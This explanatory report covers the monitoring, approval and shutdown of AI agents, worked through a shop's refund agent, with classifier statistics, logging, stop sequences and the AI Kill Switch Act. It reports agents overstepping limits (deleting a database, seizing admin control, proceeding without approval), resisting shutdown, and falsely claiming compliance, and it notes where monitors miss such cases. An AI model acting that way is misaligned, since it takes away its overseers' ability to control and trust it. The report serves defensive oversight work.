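The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. With a $100 threshold, the shop's clerk gets seven or eight requests a day, which take her about four minutes in total at the pace of Hossain and colleagues' fourth screen. With a $20 threshold, she might get more than fifty requests before lunch and would probably give less attention to a dangerous one in the afternoon.

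Some coding agents ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although many may simply dislike the proposed design. A plan also can't cover details that the agent hasn't discovered yet, and payments still need their own check.

Standing rules, which people set before the agent starts, did worse than expected in Yan's study. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the other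 group. Yan didn't establish why. The people who set rules felt no less in control than the others, so a company can't judge whether its staff's rules protect it by how confident the staff feel.

A third group in the study had a model screen the actions first. The model referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since the overreach included a call to the airport and $12 of travel insurance. But a better model wouldn't have changed the result, because this one had already caught every case.

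Anthropic's auto mode lets a classifier decide most cases without a person. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the text of web pages and files, so neither can mislead it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, it missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

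In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 143, including only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the total from 937 to 943. An attentive reviewer would add more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

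*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, criticizes them for often making users choose between a stream of prompts and a reviewing model they have little control over. The shop is in a better position because its payment system enforces the $100 limit no matter who or what reviews the requests. The shop can also test how carefully its clerk reads them. Once a week, an engineer can make up a request that any careful reader would refuse, disable its payment, add it to the queue and see whether the clerk approves it.

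### Records that the agent can't alter

Alarms depend on records of what the agent did. OpenAI says these records should show, at a minimum, who started the work, which agent did it, what it attempted, what the controls decided and what changed as a result. The shop's record of the refund to the new account might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Customer 55210, logged in at 2.02 p.m. |
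| Agent | Refund agent, running copy 3 |
| Task | Case 8841, cracked lamp |
| Action | Refund $40 to account 7302 |
| Decision | Denied, because the customer added the account in this session |
| Result | No money moved |

The decision and the result need separate lines because they can differ. A payment the engine allowed may fail at the bank, and one it denied may go out by a path the engine doesn't cover. The payment system itself should therefore record the result. If the two lines don't match, someone should investigate at once.

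The agent must not be able to change these records. Otherwise, an agent that has exceeded its limits could remove the evidence by mistake, under an attacker's influence or to finish its task. Lee and colleagues found that agents sometimes falsely claim compliance, so an agent's own account cannot replace the records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports. According to Turner, the NCSC wants logs to be immutable where possible. In practice, the gateway and the payment system send each entry to a separate service that can add entries but not edit them. An alarm should also go off if entries stop arriving while the agent is working.

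Complete records would let many investigators see the names, addresses and complaints of everyone who asked for a refund. OpenAI suggests keeping references and details of each decision while minimising sensitive content. The shop's record contains the case number, 8841, and the customer's message stays in the case system.

### Why blocked attempts deserve attention

The duty manager has reason to review the denied refund even though it did no harm. A denial is evidence that the agent made a mistake, that someone manipulated it or that the rule is too strict, and each of these requires a change. The Five Eyes agencies want reviewers to give priority to cases where a guardrail has triggered or a person has refused an action.

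The agent's next action can matter more than the denied one. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt. A log of only completed actions would omit both attempts. For the refund agent, one denial may involve an honest customer with a new bank account, but denials for account 7302 in five different customers' cases suggest attempted theft.

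People would soon tire of an alarm for every denial. The payroll company Gusto found a classifier denial in about 10 per cent of its Claude Code sessions, and Anthropic escalates to a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. The shop can set its alarm to go off at the second denial in one case, or at the second case involving the same account.

### Nine real alerts among a thousand

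A policy engine logs every attempt it blocks. To find harmful actions that no rule blocked, a company needs a detector, which is a program or model that flags suspicious behaviour. Detectors also flag harmless actions, and when harmful ones are rare, false alerts can easily outnumber real ones.

Suppose a large retailer's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them overstep. The detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,990.

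```
false alerts        = 0.01 × 99,990  ≈ 1,000
all alerts          = 9 + 1,000      = 1,009
share that is real  = 9 / 1,009      ≈ 0.9%
```

The retailer's staff dismiss about 111 false alerts for every real one. At three minutes each, the alerts take 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for six people. If these people became as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts, they would recognise about one real alert every two days.

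Because oversteps are so rare, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions produces far more false alerts than real ones. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

Ranking alerts by possible harm helps staff spend their time well. Suppose they can read 100 alerts a day and the ranking puts seven of the nine real ones in the top 100. They find those seven and never read the other two. If they picked 100 alerts at random, they would find about one real one.

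Narrower rules reduce the number of alerts. Suppose 5,000 of the daily actions move money, send data out or change permissions, and these include eight of the ten oversteps. If the detector checks only those actions and catches seven of the eight, it produces about 57 alerts. The other two oversteps go unchecked.

| What staff read | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share real | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
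| Every alert | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 50 hours |
| The 100 highest-ranked | 100 | 7 | 7% | 5 hours |
| Alerts about consequential actions | 57 | 7 | 12% | 3 hours |

A slower second check can also remove false alerts, though it removes some real ones too. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overeager ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, reduced the false alerts to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. At the retailer, the second stage would reduce the alerts from about 8,500 a day to about 400, and the oversteps caught from nine to eight.

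Automatic containment doesn't reduce the number of alerts, but it gives staff more time to read them. If the system holds each flagged action until somebody has read the alert, staff can deal with a midnight overstep in the morning. But holding all 1,009 flagged actions would delay 1,000 legitimate ones, compared with 50 under the narrower rules. OpenAI advises limiting automatic responses to containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. Many blocked actions never need a person, because the agent finds a safer way to continue. Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that only about 7 per cent of chats under its automated review interrupt the user.

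OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests that reviewing alerts can take little work. In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, according to IT Brief UK. That is about seven a day, many of them from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but any cases that both missed would not show up in this comparison.

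### An escalation ladder for the refund agent

Someone has to receive the alerts that remain. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the IT services company Avanade, doesn't let an agent go live unless there is a named person to contact if it breaks. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, he says the question of whom to contact often "has no real answer".

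The named person may be asleep, so each step of the shop's escalation ladder has a time limit and a default that takes effect automatically if no one responds in time.

| Event | Who decides | Time limit | Default if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs approval | Clerk on the refund desk | Two working hours | The shop refuses the refund and the case goes to the duty manager |
| An alarm goes off | Duty manager | 10 minutes | The payment system refuses all the agent's refunds |
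| The duty manager hasn't answered | Head of customer service | 30 minutes | The agent gets no new cases |
| The head of customer service hasn't answered | On-call engineer | 30 minutes | The agent's platform shuts it down |

The time limits are examples, and each shop has to set its own based on how fast its agent works. At full speed, the refund agent would reach its daily cap long before the duty manager's ten minutes were up. If the payment system limits all copies of the agent to a combined one refund a minute, which is more than enough for 150 cases a day, they can pay out at most $1,000 in those ten minutes. A shop whose duty manager may need an hour has to accept a possible loss of $6,000 or slow the agent down further.

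An alarm about customer data needs a stricter default, because the shop can't take back a disclosure. The system should suspend the agent immediately and let the duty manager decide whether it may resume.

People can also respond to an alarm wrongly, as OpenAI's on-call staff did two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The shop can require anyone who dismisses an alarm to write down why. It can also send the next alarm of the same kind one level higher, to someone who hasn't already decided that it is harmless.

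### When the agent asks for help

The agent can also escalate to a person itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to Resilient Cyber. The shop should make it easy for the agent to ask questions, because they can raise problems that no rule describes. For example, the refund agent might report that a customer seems to be asking for a replacement in one sentence and a refund in the next.

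But an agent asks only if it recognises that something is wrong. An agent that has misread its task may see no need to ask, and one that follows a planted instruction may treat it as the customer's wish. The off-switch game predicts that a confidently mistaken agent won't ask either, since it expects to gain nothing by asking. Some agents recognise the problem and carry on anyway, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it realised that its target was a real company.

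An agent may also ask a question and not wait for the answer. According to Socket, GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked and then continued without approval. So when the refund agent asks for help with a case, the payment system should block refunds for that case until a member of staff has replied.

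## Stopping an agent without its cooperation

Blocking refunds on one case leaves the agent free to work on the others. If the duty manager wants to stop it altogether, she can't rely on telling it to stop, because some models have continued a task after being told to shut down. She has to stop it through the computers, accounts and connections it depends on, and the agent must not have permission to change them.

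Turner reports NCSC advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an autonomous agent immediately. Doing so takes more than one action. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with software identities, describes an AI kill switch as a combination of measures, such as revoking credentials, cutting off tools and restoring a known-safe configuration. Even for a small system like the refund agent, a complete stop takes seven steps.

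### The stop sequence

| Step | What the shop does | What may still continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt the process | The hosting platform ends every copy of the agent | Requests that other systems have already received |
| 2. Cut the link to the model | A gateway refuses the agent's calls to the model provider | Actions that the model has already proposed |
| 3. Revoke credentials | The credential service issues nothing new, and the payment system rejects what it issued before | Payments that the system has already accepted |
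| 4. Block the network | The firewall closes the agent's connections | Jobs waiting on other machines |
| 5. Cancel queued work | An engineer empties the queue of unpaid refunds | Other agents and timed jobs |
| 6. Stop sub-agents and scheduled restarts | The platform ends agents that this one started, and disables its timetable | Anything missing from the shop's inventory |
| 7. Verify | Staff check the payment records and the bank account for new refunds | Nothing, if the records are complete |

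Many hosting platforms automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly, so a copy the engineer ends by hand may be running again within seconds. To stop the agent, she has to set the number of copies to zero.

Turner reports that the NCSC expects that stopping an agent will take more than ending its process, and that it wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model. Without the model, the agent can't choose another step. Cutting that link also stops any copy the engineer has failed to find, provided the copy uses the same gateway. But if the model has just proposed twenty refunds in one reply, the harness can still submit all twenty after the link is cut.

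OpenAI stresses that stopping execution and revoking authority are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Suppose the engineer stops the agent but forgets a worker, a bounded program that takes refunds from a queue and submits them with its own token. The worker will keep paying refunds. If she instead revokes the worker's token and leaves the agent running, the payments stop, but the agent can still look for another way to finish its task.

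Revocation also has to reach the system that checks the token. Many tokens are signed statements that a payment system can verify without contacting the issuer. This makes each check faster, but it doesn't show whether someone has cancelled the token. For a cancellation to take effect before the token expires, the payment system has to check every token against a list of revoked ones, and refuse the payment if it can't read the list. OpenAI therefore wants a suspension to prevent new credentials from being issued, end the affected tasks and sessions, and notify downstream systems.

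When the firewall blocks the agent's connections, it should leave open the path that the gateway and the payment system use to send their log entries. Otherwise the shop loses its records when investigators most need them.

Steps 5 and 6 are easy to forget because the work they cover may be on machines where the agent never ran. Gulf News warns that people can see a quiet dashboard and think a problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. A schedule that starts the agent at six every morning would restart it the next day with the same fault. If every sub-agent's token carries the number of the original task, the engineer can find all the sub-agents by searching for that number.

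To verify the stop, staff should watch the payment records at least until the longest-lived token expires. They should also look for refused attempts, because any attempt after the stop means something is still running.

The steps are quick to carry out, and one script can start them all together. The duty manager doesn't have to wait for the script, because the payment system can refuse all the agent's refunds while the engineer deals with the rest.

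### Commands that must arrive and permits that run out

A stop command has to reach every computer involved, and each computer has to act on it. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, builds a simple kill switch using a flag that the harness reads before every step. He wants the flag to be outside the agent so that the agent can't switch itself back on. He also recommends controls that fail closed, but his example code treats a missing flag as permission to continue. If somebody deleted the flag or misspelled its name, the agent would keep running until it reached a separate limit of 50 steps.

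With expiring authority, the agent's permission to act lapses after a short time unless something outside the agent renews it, so stopping the agent doesn't depend on a message getting through. Some trains work on the same principle, braking if the driver stops pressing a handle or pedal.

For the refund agent, the payment system could accept refunds only while a 60-second permit is valid. Every 15 seconds, a small renewal service would check that log entries are arriving, the alarm system works and nobody has ordered a stop. It would extend the permit only if all three checks pass. ClawForge's *Why AI assistants need a kill switch*, a vendor's blog post, recommends a similar design for assistants on many laptops. That design uses a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and fails secure by default.

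| What goes wrong | Stop command | 60-second permit |
|---|---|---|
| The control system crashes | Nobody can send the command, and the agent carries on | Renewals end, and refunds stop within a minute |
| The connection to the payment system breaks | The command doesn't arrive | Renewals don't arrive either, and refunds stop |
| The agent misbehaves and nobody notices | Nobody sends the command | Renewals continue, and so do the refunds |
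| An attacker takes over the control system | The attacker can suppress the command | The attacker can keep renewing the permit |
| A harmless fault interrupts the signal | The agent carries on, as it should | Honest customers have to wait |

The permit fails safely when the control system is down, but it doesn't help detect misbehaviour. The shop also needs a stop command, and the simplest one makes the renewal service stop renewing the permit.

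A shorter permit reduces the possible loss but causes more false stops. If one renewal in 100 fails at random, the 60-second permit lapses only after three failures in a row, which happens about once in six months. A 20-second permit would lapse after a single failure, or about 58 times a day. Real faults tend to come in clusters, so the 60-second permit would lapse more often than once in six months. But a long fault in the control system is a good reason to stop paying refunds.

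Short-lived credentials provide some of the same protection. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* so that agents don't run indefinitely. But a harness may request a new credential whenever the old one expires, and if the credential service grants every request without checking, the agent never loses its authority.

### The refund agent's time to stop

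Suppose the refund agent starts paying $100 refunds that the shop doesn't owe, at one a second, or $6,000 a minute. The alarm goes off after 10 minutes. The duty manager takes 5 minutes to decide, and ending the agent takes 1 minute. Just before the agent ends, the forgotten worker receives a token that is valid for 15 minutes.

| Time | Event | Paid out so far, without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 p.m. | The wrong refunds begin | $0 |
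| 2.10 p.m. | The alarm goes off | $60,000 |
| 2.15 p.m. | The duty manager decides to stop the agent | $90,000 |
| 2.16 p.m. | The agent's process ends | $96,000 |
| 2.31 p.m. | The worker's token expires | Up to $186,000 |

The agent is off at 2.16, but the worker can pay out up to $90,000 more if enough refunds are waiting in its queue. The shop has to measure its time to stop up to the last payment, not the end of the process, so that time is up to 31 minutes.

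The $20,000 daily cap takes effect after 200 seconds, more than six minutes before the alarm, so the loss is the same whether the stop takes a minute or an hour. The cap also covers the worker if the payment system counts the worker's refunds towards the same total. With a limit of one refund a minute across all copies, the agent would pay out only $1,600 by 2.16, and the worker at most $1,500 after that.

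Without those limits, the shop saves the most by shortening the longest delays. Ending the process in one second instead of a minute saves $5,900. Halving the detection time saves $30,000, and cancelling the worker's token at 2.16 saves up to $90,000.

The shop can also have the payment system hold each refund for 30 minutes before sending the money. All 960 wrong refunds would then still be pending at 2.16, and staff could cancel them. Few customers would notice the extra half hour. But the hold has to last longer than it takes to stop the agent. If the alarm took 40 minutes, the agent would stop at 2.46, and the refunds from the first 16 minutes would already have been sent.

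According to Gulf News, OpenAI's responders have 30 minutes from being paged about one of its most severe monitoring alerts to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the activity should pause. With the refund agent running at full speed and no cap, a 30-minute check would cost the shop $180,000. The shop would do better to suspend refunds as soon as a severe alarm goes off and investigate afterwards.

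### One agent or the whole fleet

OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority affected, so that useful work can continue. If one of ten copies of the refund agent goes wrong, the shop can end that copy and keep the other nine running. JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* advertises a way to halt one agent in seconds without stopping the others. Straiker's *AI Agent Kill Switch* also describes milder measures, such as taking away an agent's tools or suspending its session.

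Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity. They can then limit or revoke each workload's access through the controls of the cloud platform they already use, so they may not need a new product.

A narrow stop is enough only if the fault is confined to one agent. The ten copies share a model and a set of instructions, so an update that makes one copy misbehave may affect the others within minutes. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so stopping one would have achieved very little. OpenAI's guide lists the possible exposure of other deployments as one factor in how serious an incident is.

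The shop can stop every copy of the refund agent and restart each one once staff have cleared it, because at 150 cases a day, a two-hour stop delays only about a dozen refunds. Stopping every agent that schedules operations at a hospital would be much more disruptive, so the hospital needs records that let staff quickly identify the agent at fault.

### Unfinished work and rollback

A stop can interrupt a refund halfway. Suppose a shop's system processes a $40 refund by first marking the order as refunded and then sending the money. If the stop comes between the two steps, the customer never gets her money. If the system sends the money first and is stopped before it marks the order, she may get the refund twice, because the order still isn't marked as refunded when the system restarts.

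Within one database, a programmer can make the system record both changes or neither. That doesn't work across two companies, because the shop's database can't reverse what the bank has done. The shop can instead give each refund a unique reference and record that reference before sending the money. After a stop, staff look up every open reference with the payment provider and complete or cancel each refund.

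The deployer needs a safe state for each kind of work, a condition in which unfinished work can wait for hours without getting worse. For a coding agent, this may be an unmerged draft. For an agent that updates servers, it may be the old version, which keeps running until the new one passes its tests. An agent partway through moving a database may be far from any safe state, so its deployer should divide the job into steps that each end in a safe state.

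The shop can then either pause an agent or halt it. A pause, one of the controls that Hemingway tests, lets the agent finish its current step and then makes it wait for a person. The pause needs a time limit, after which the hard stop takes over, because otherwise a step that never finishes would keep the agent running.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo the changes it has already made. In OpenAI's response plan, recovering and learning come after stopping and containing. How much the shop can recover depends on how far each action got.

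| Effect at the time of the stop | What the shop can do |
|---|---|
| A refund is waiting in the queue | Cancel it |
| A refund is on its way to the bank | Ask the payment provider to stop it, perhaps in time |
| A customer has received a wrong refund | Ask for the money back |
| An order wrongly shows as refunded | Correct the entry from the log |
| A stranger has received a customer's address | Warn the customer, since nobody can undo the disclosure |

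Restoring the previous night's backup would quickly correct the order records, but it would also erase every sale made since then. The shop should reverse only the agent's entries, which it can find if the agent has its own identity. A person has to check any record that someone else has since changed.

This takes time as well as money. With the daily cap, staff have to examine 200 refunds of $100 each, which takes ten hours at three minutes per refund. Without the cap, the 960 refunds before 2.16 would take 48 hours. OpenAI suggests agents can help reconstruct what happened.

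### Who may stop it, and who may restart it

At the shop, the duty manager and the on-call engineer can each stop the agent alone. A mistaken stop delays some refunds, while finding a second person to agree would cost $6,000 a minute with the agent running at full speed.

Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. Gulf News argues that a company should agree on both decisions before an incident, because technical teams know how to disconnect a system, and business and risk teams know what an interruption would affect. OpenAI wants each production deployment to have written requirements for resuming work. Before a restart, the shop could require the head of customer service and the on-call engineer to confirm together that they know the cause, staff have dealt with unfinished refunds, the old credentials no longer work, and the payment system denies a prohibited test refund.

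Some products can stop an agent automatically. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions Trust3 AI, whose switch can act when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. An automatic stop would have saved the shop the five minutes the duty manager took, which would have cost $30,000 without a cap. It will also sometimes halt an agent that has done nothing wrong, but the shop can tolerate that. An automatic restart is much riskier, because the fault may still be there.

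IT Brew raises the possibility that an agent capable of escaping its boundaries could also turn off the kill switch. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a package store they shared, so the shop shouldn't run its stop controls on any service the agent uses. An expiring permit adds protection because an agent that disabled the renewal service would lose its own permission to pay refunds, although an agent that took over the service could keep renewing the permit.

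Staff have to be able to reach the switch during an incident. If the engineer can log in only through a system that the incident has brought down, she needs a second way in, such as an emergency account with the payment provider.

### Drills that measure the time to stop

OpenAI also recommends response drills for a compromised capability, such as a tool an attacker controls, but its guide doesn't specify how quickly a stop should work. The shop therefore has to measure how long its own stop takes and decide whether the loss during that time is acceptable.

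For a drill, an engineer runs the agent against a copy of the payment system and has it issue refunds to test accounts. The duty manager knows drills happen, but not when. The engineer records the times of the first wrong refund, the alarm, the decision, the command and the last refund the payment system accepts. If the company measured only from the command to the end of the process, it would record one minute instead of 31 for the drill in the shop's example.

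The drill should start with work in the queue, a sub-agent running and a recently issued token still valid, because a test system without them would hide the most serious mistakes. Another drill can start with the control system switched off, to test whether the permit lapses. At least one drill should take place at night.

The shop should plan for the slowest drill. If nine drills take 12 minutes and one takes 50 because the duty manager's phone was off, the average is just under 16 minutes. In the slowest case, a 30-minute hold on refunds would still let the first 20 minutes of refunds leave the bank, even though the hold is nearly twice the average.

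After the stop, staff should also practise recovery by finding every test refund and restarting the agent, because a team that has never restarted its agent may hesitate to stop it. Gulf News recommends that independent tests cover identifying the problem, containing it and restoring services safely.

### What CrowdStrike's kill switch stops

In 2026, security companies began selling products that stop AI agents. CrowdStrike, one of the largest, announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November as part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors and controls agents inside companies. Two months earlier, an executive had told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike had no kill switch in the form customers might expect. SiliconANGLE reported that the gateway the switch now relies on was then still in pre-beta, an early stage of testing.

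CrowdStrike's announcement describes a switch that ends a running agent, keeps it from starting again on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cuts its access to the company network. An authorised administrator has to trigger it, and every action goes into an audit trail. But CrowdStrike says the switch works first at the gateway and only "soon" on the endpoint, the laptop or server where the agent runs.

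CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, the product page, made a narrower claim in late November.

| Function | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cut access to chosen models and providers at the gateway | Available |
| Stop agents at the gateway by type | Coming soon |
| End the agent's process on the endpoint | Planned |
| Block a relaunch and cut access to the company network | Part of the launch announcement, but absent from the product page's description of the switch |
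| Extend Falcon Guardian to Linux and cloud workloads | Coming soon |

In early December, DQ Channels still described ending the process on the endpoint as the next step. CrowdStrike tells customers to base purchases on currently available features.

The available function matches step 2 of the stop sequence. If the refund agent's calls to its model went through the gateway, the switch would stop it from choosing new actions. The switch would also stop any other agent at the shop that used the same provider through the gateway, because it can't yet target one type of agent. The forgotten worker doesn't use a model, so it could keep paying refunds until its token expired.

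Companies could already end an agent's process or revoke its key, and TechRadar lists controls similar to CrowdStrike's off switch from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* nevertheless quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, as saying that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". A central switch is still useful to a company with agents on hundreds of laptops, because its security team may not know where all the agents are. A buyer should test the product in its own drill before relying on the vendor's description.

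### Too late, out of reach or too disruptive

Critics of kill switches often start with timing. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga said that having a kill switch doesn't tell you when to use it, and that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. Past incidents support him. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. UK AISI's staff ended their test runs within an hour of the alert in July, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun about three days earlier. Hemingway recounts a story from another blog about four research agents that ran for eleven days while every health check looked normal. Two of them were passing messages back and forth in a loop, and nobody noticed until the bill reached $47,000.

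A switch alone can't answer this objection. If an action takes seconds and nobody can undo it, the deployer has to block it in advance or delay it. For slower harm, a spending cap limits the loss while people work out what is happening. With a cap of $500 a day, the research agents could have spent at most $5,500 in eleven days. Factories similarly use emergency stops in addition to the guards around a machine, because somebody has to notice the danger before pressing the button.

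Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, rejects the kill switch in favor of containment. That is fair if a kill switch means only a button that ends a process. NHIMG defines the term more broadly, as a means of containment, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

Another objection is that copies of the agent may be running elsewhere. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down from a single point. Gulf News adds that a provider can control its own service but not versions of a model that others run independently. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal shutdown switch is nearly impossible today, and compared it to shutting down the internet globally.

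This is a strong objection to a promise to switch off a model everywhere, but the shop needs much less than that. Once the payment system rejects the refund agent's credentials, it also refuses requests from any copy using them, even one on an unknown computer. The shop can't recall customer data that a copy has already taken, or stop the copy from bothering somebody else. Rebholz advises controlling one's own agents and using ordinary defences against everyone else's. Hugging Face had to rely on such defences because it couldn't switch off OpenAI's agents, and it contained the attack within its own systems.

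The last objection is that stopping an agent may interrupt a service people depend on. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services built on it. This risk is real, and it can also make people slow to act. A manager who expects a stop to close the warehouse will want to be very sure before she orders one, and the agent does more damage while she waits.

Narrow stops and safe states reduce the disruption, but an essential service also needs a way to keep running without the agent. At the shop, the bounded tool that refunds scanned returns doesn't use the agent, and clerks can handle the complaints by hand. The shop can test this by switching the agent off for a quiet day. If the clerks can't manage 150 cases, the shop should train more clerks before it gives the agent any more work.

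## Who must be able to stop an agent

The shop's engineer can carry out every step of the stop sequence because the shop runs the refund agent itself. Many companies instead rent an agent that runs on a provider's machines. A duty manager there may still have a stop button, but it works only if the provider's software acts on it.

### The shop's agent and the provider's agent

OpenAI distinguishes deployments by who manages the agent and its harness. When the deployer manages them, it controls the machines the agent runs on, the credentials and the access rules, while the provider runs the model and processes the text it receives. When the provider operates the platform and the harness, it also has to secure the service and keep its customers' agents apart. The deployer still decides who may use the agent, which data and applications it can reach, and when someone has to approve an action.

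| | The shop runs the agent | The provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime and harness | Shop | Provider |
| Credentials for the shop's systems | The shop issues and holds them | The shop issues them, and the provider may store them |
| Access to the model | Provider | Provider |
| Logs | The shop has the agent's actions, and the provider has the calls to the model | The provider has both, and the shop has the entries in its own systems |
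| What the shop can stop alone | The process, its connections, its credentials and the refunds | The credentials and the refunds |
| What the provider can stop alone | The model, for one customer or for all | The model and the agent's process |

The shop can refuse the agent's refunds wherever the agent runs, because it owns the payment system. The shop has to cancel a credential with whoever issued it. If the shop has given the provider a key to an outside payment service, clicking "disconnect" in the provider's console may only delete the provider's copy. Any other copy will work until the shop cancels the key with the payment service.

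In a mixed deployment, an agent on the provider's platform may reach the shop's order database through a connector, a small program inside the shop's network. OpenAI points out that the customer remains responsible for the connector even when a remote agent starts the request. Switching off the connector also gives the shop another way to stop the agent, because it cuts the agent's access to everything behind the connector.

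A third company may also be involved, for example when a help-desk software vendor adds an agent built on another company's model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says that companies don't always know when their vendors turn on AI functions. The shop can't stop an agent it doesn't know about, so its inventory has to include the software it rents.

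### What to settle by contract

Bhargava says some companies already ask AI vendors for the power to intervene because they can't shut off a system that runs on someone else's premises. The shop might ask its vendor for these terms.

| Question | Term the shop might ask for |
|---|---|
| Who can order a stop? | The duty manager or the on-call engineer, without the vendor's approval |
| How soon does it take effect? | Within five minutes, at any hour |
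| What does it cover? | The process, queued work, sub-agents, scheduled runs and stored credentials |
| Which records does the shop get? | Every action, sent to the shop's own log as it happens |
| What if the vendor has to suspend the model? | Immediate notice and a list of unfinished cases |
| What if the agent gains a new function? | The function stays off until the shop accepts it |
| Who can restart the agent? | Only the shop |

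The shop still needs its own controls even with these terms. If the vendor promises to stop the agent within four hours, an agent issuing one refund a minute could issue 240 in that time. At $100 each, the refunds would total $24,000, so the shop would depend on its $20,000 cap to limit the loss. If the vendor breaks its promise, the shop may be entitled to compensation later, but the contract can't block the refunds.

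The contract should also say who bears a loss. Bhargava expects causation to be hard to prove when a vendor's model and a customer's data both contributed to the harm. She adds that some states won't accept the defence that the AI did it. A small shop will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can practise stopping the agent during the trial period and choose another vendor if stopping it takes too long.

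### A switch for a model and a switch for one agent

A provider can cut off a model for everyone who uses it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the restriction later that month. In the meantime, an agent that depended on either model would have stopped working, even if it had done nothing wrong.

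That is far too broad a response to one faulty refund agent. The provider could suspend only the shop's account, but this would also stop any other agents the shop runs on it. The provider may not notice the fault, since it has no record of which lamps arrived broken. Cutting off the model also does not cancel a token or empty the queue of unpaid refunds.

The shop can stop only its own agent, which is not enough when the fault is in the model. If an update makes the model behave badly for 10,000 customers, each of them has to notice the problem and stop its own agent, whereas the provider can withdraw the update for all of them at once. The provider can also act when a deployer is careless or is itself the attacker.

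If a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the provider cannot shut it down, so only the company's own controls can stop it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) concerns the provider's means of shutting down an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill applies to companies that operate such a system, or one that incorporates it, offer the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

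The shop isn't covered, because it earns far less than $500 million from the model. Bhargava reads the bill as aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them. However, the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so which companies are covered could change.

Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

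- stop the system from processing requests
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) adds the ability to throttle a system, meaning to slow it or reduce its computing power. The bill itself lists throttling only as one of the measures the department must consider when it writes the rules, along with moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

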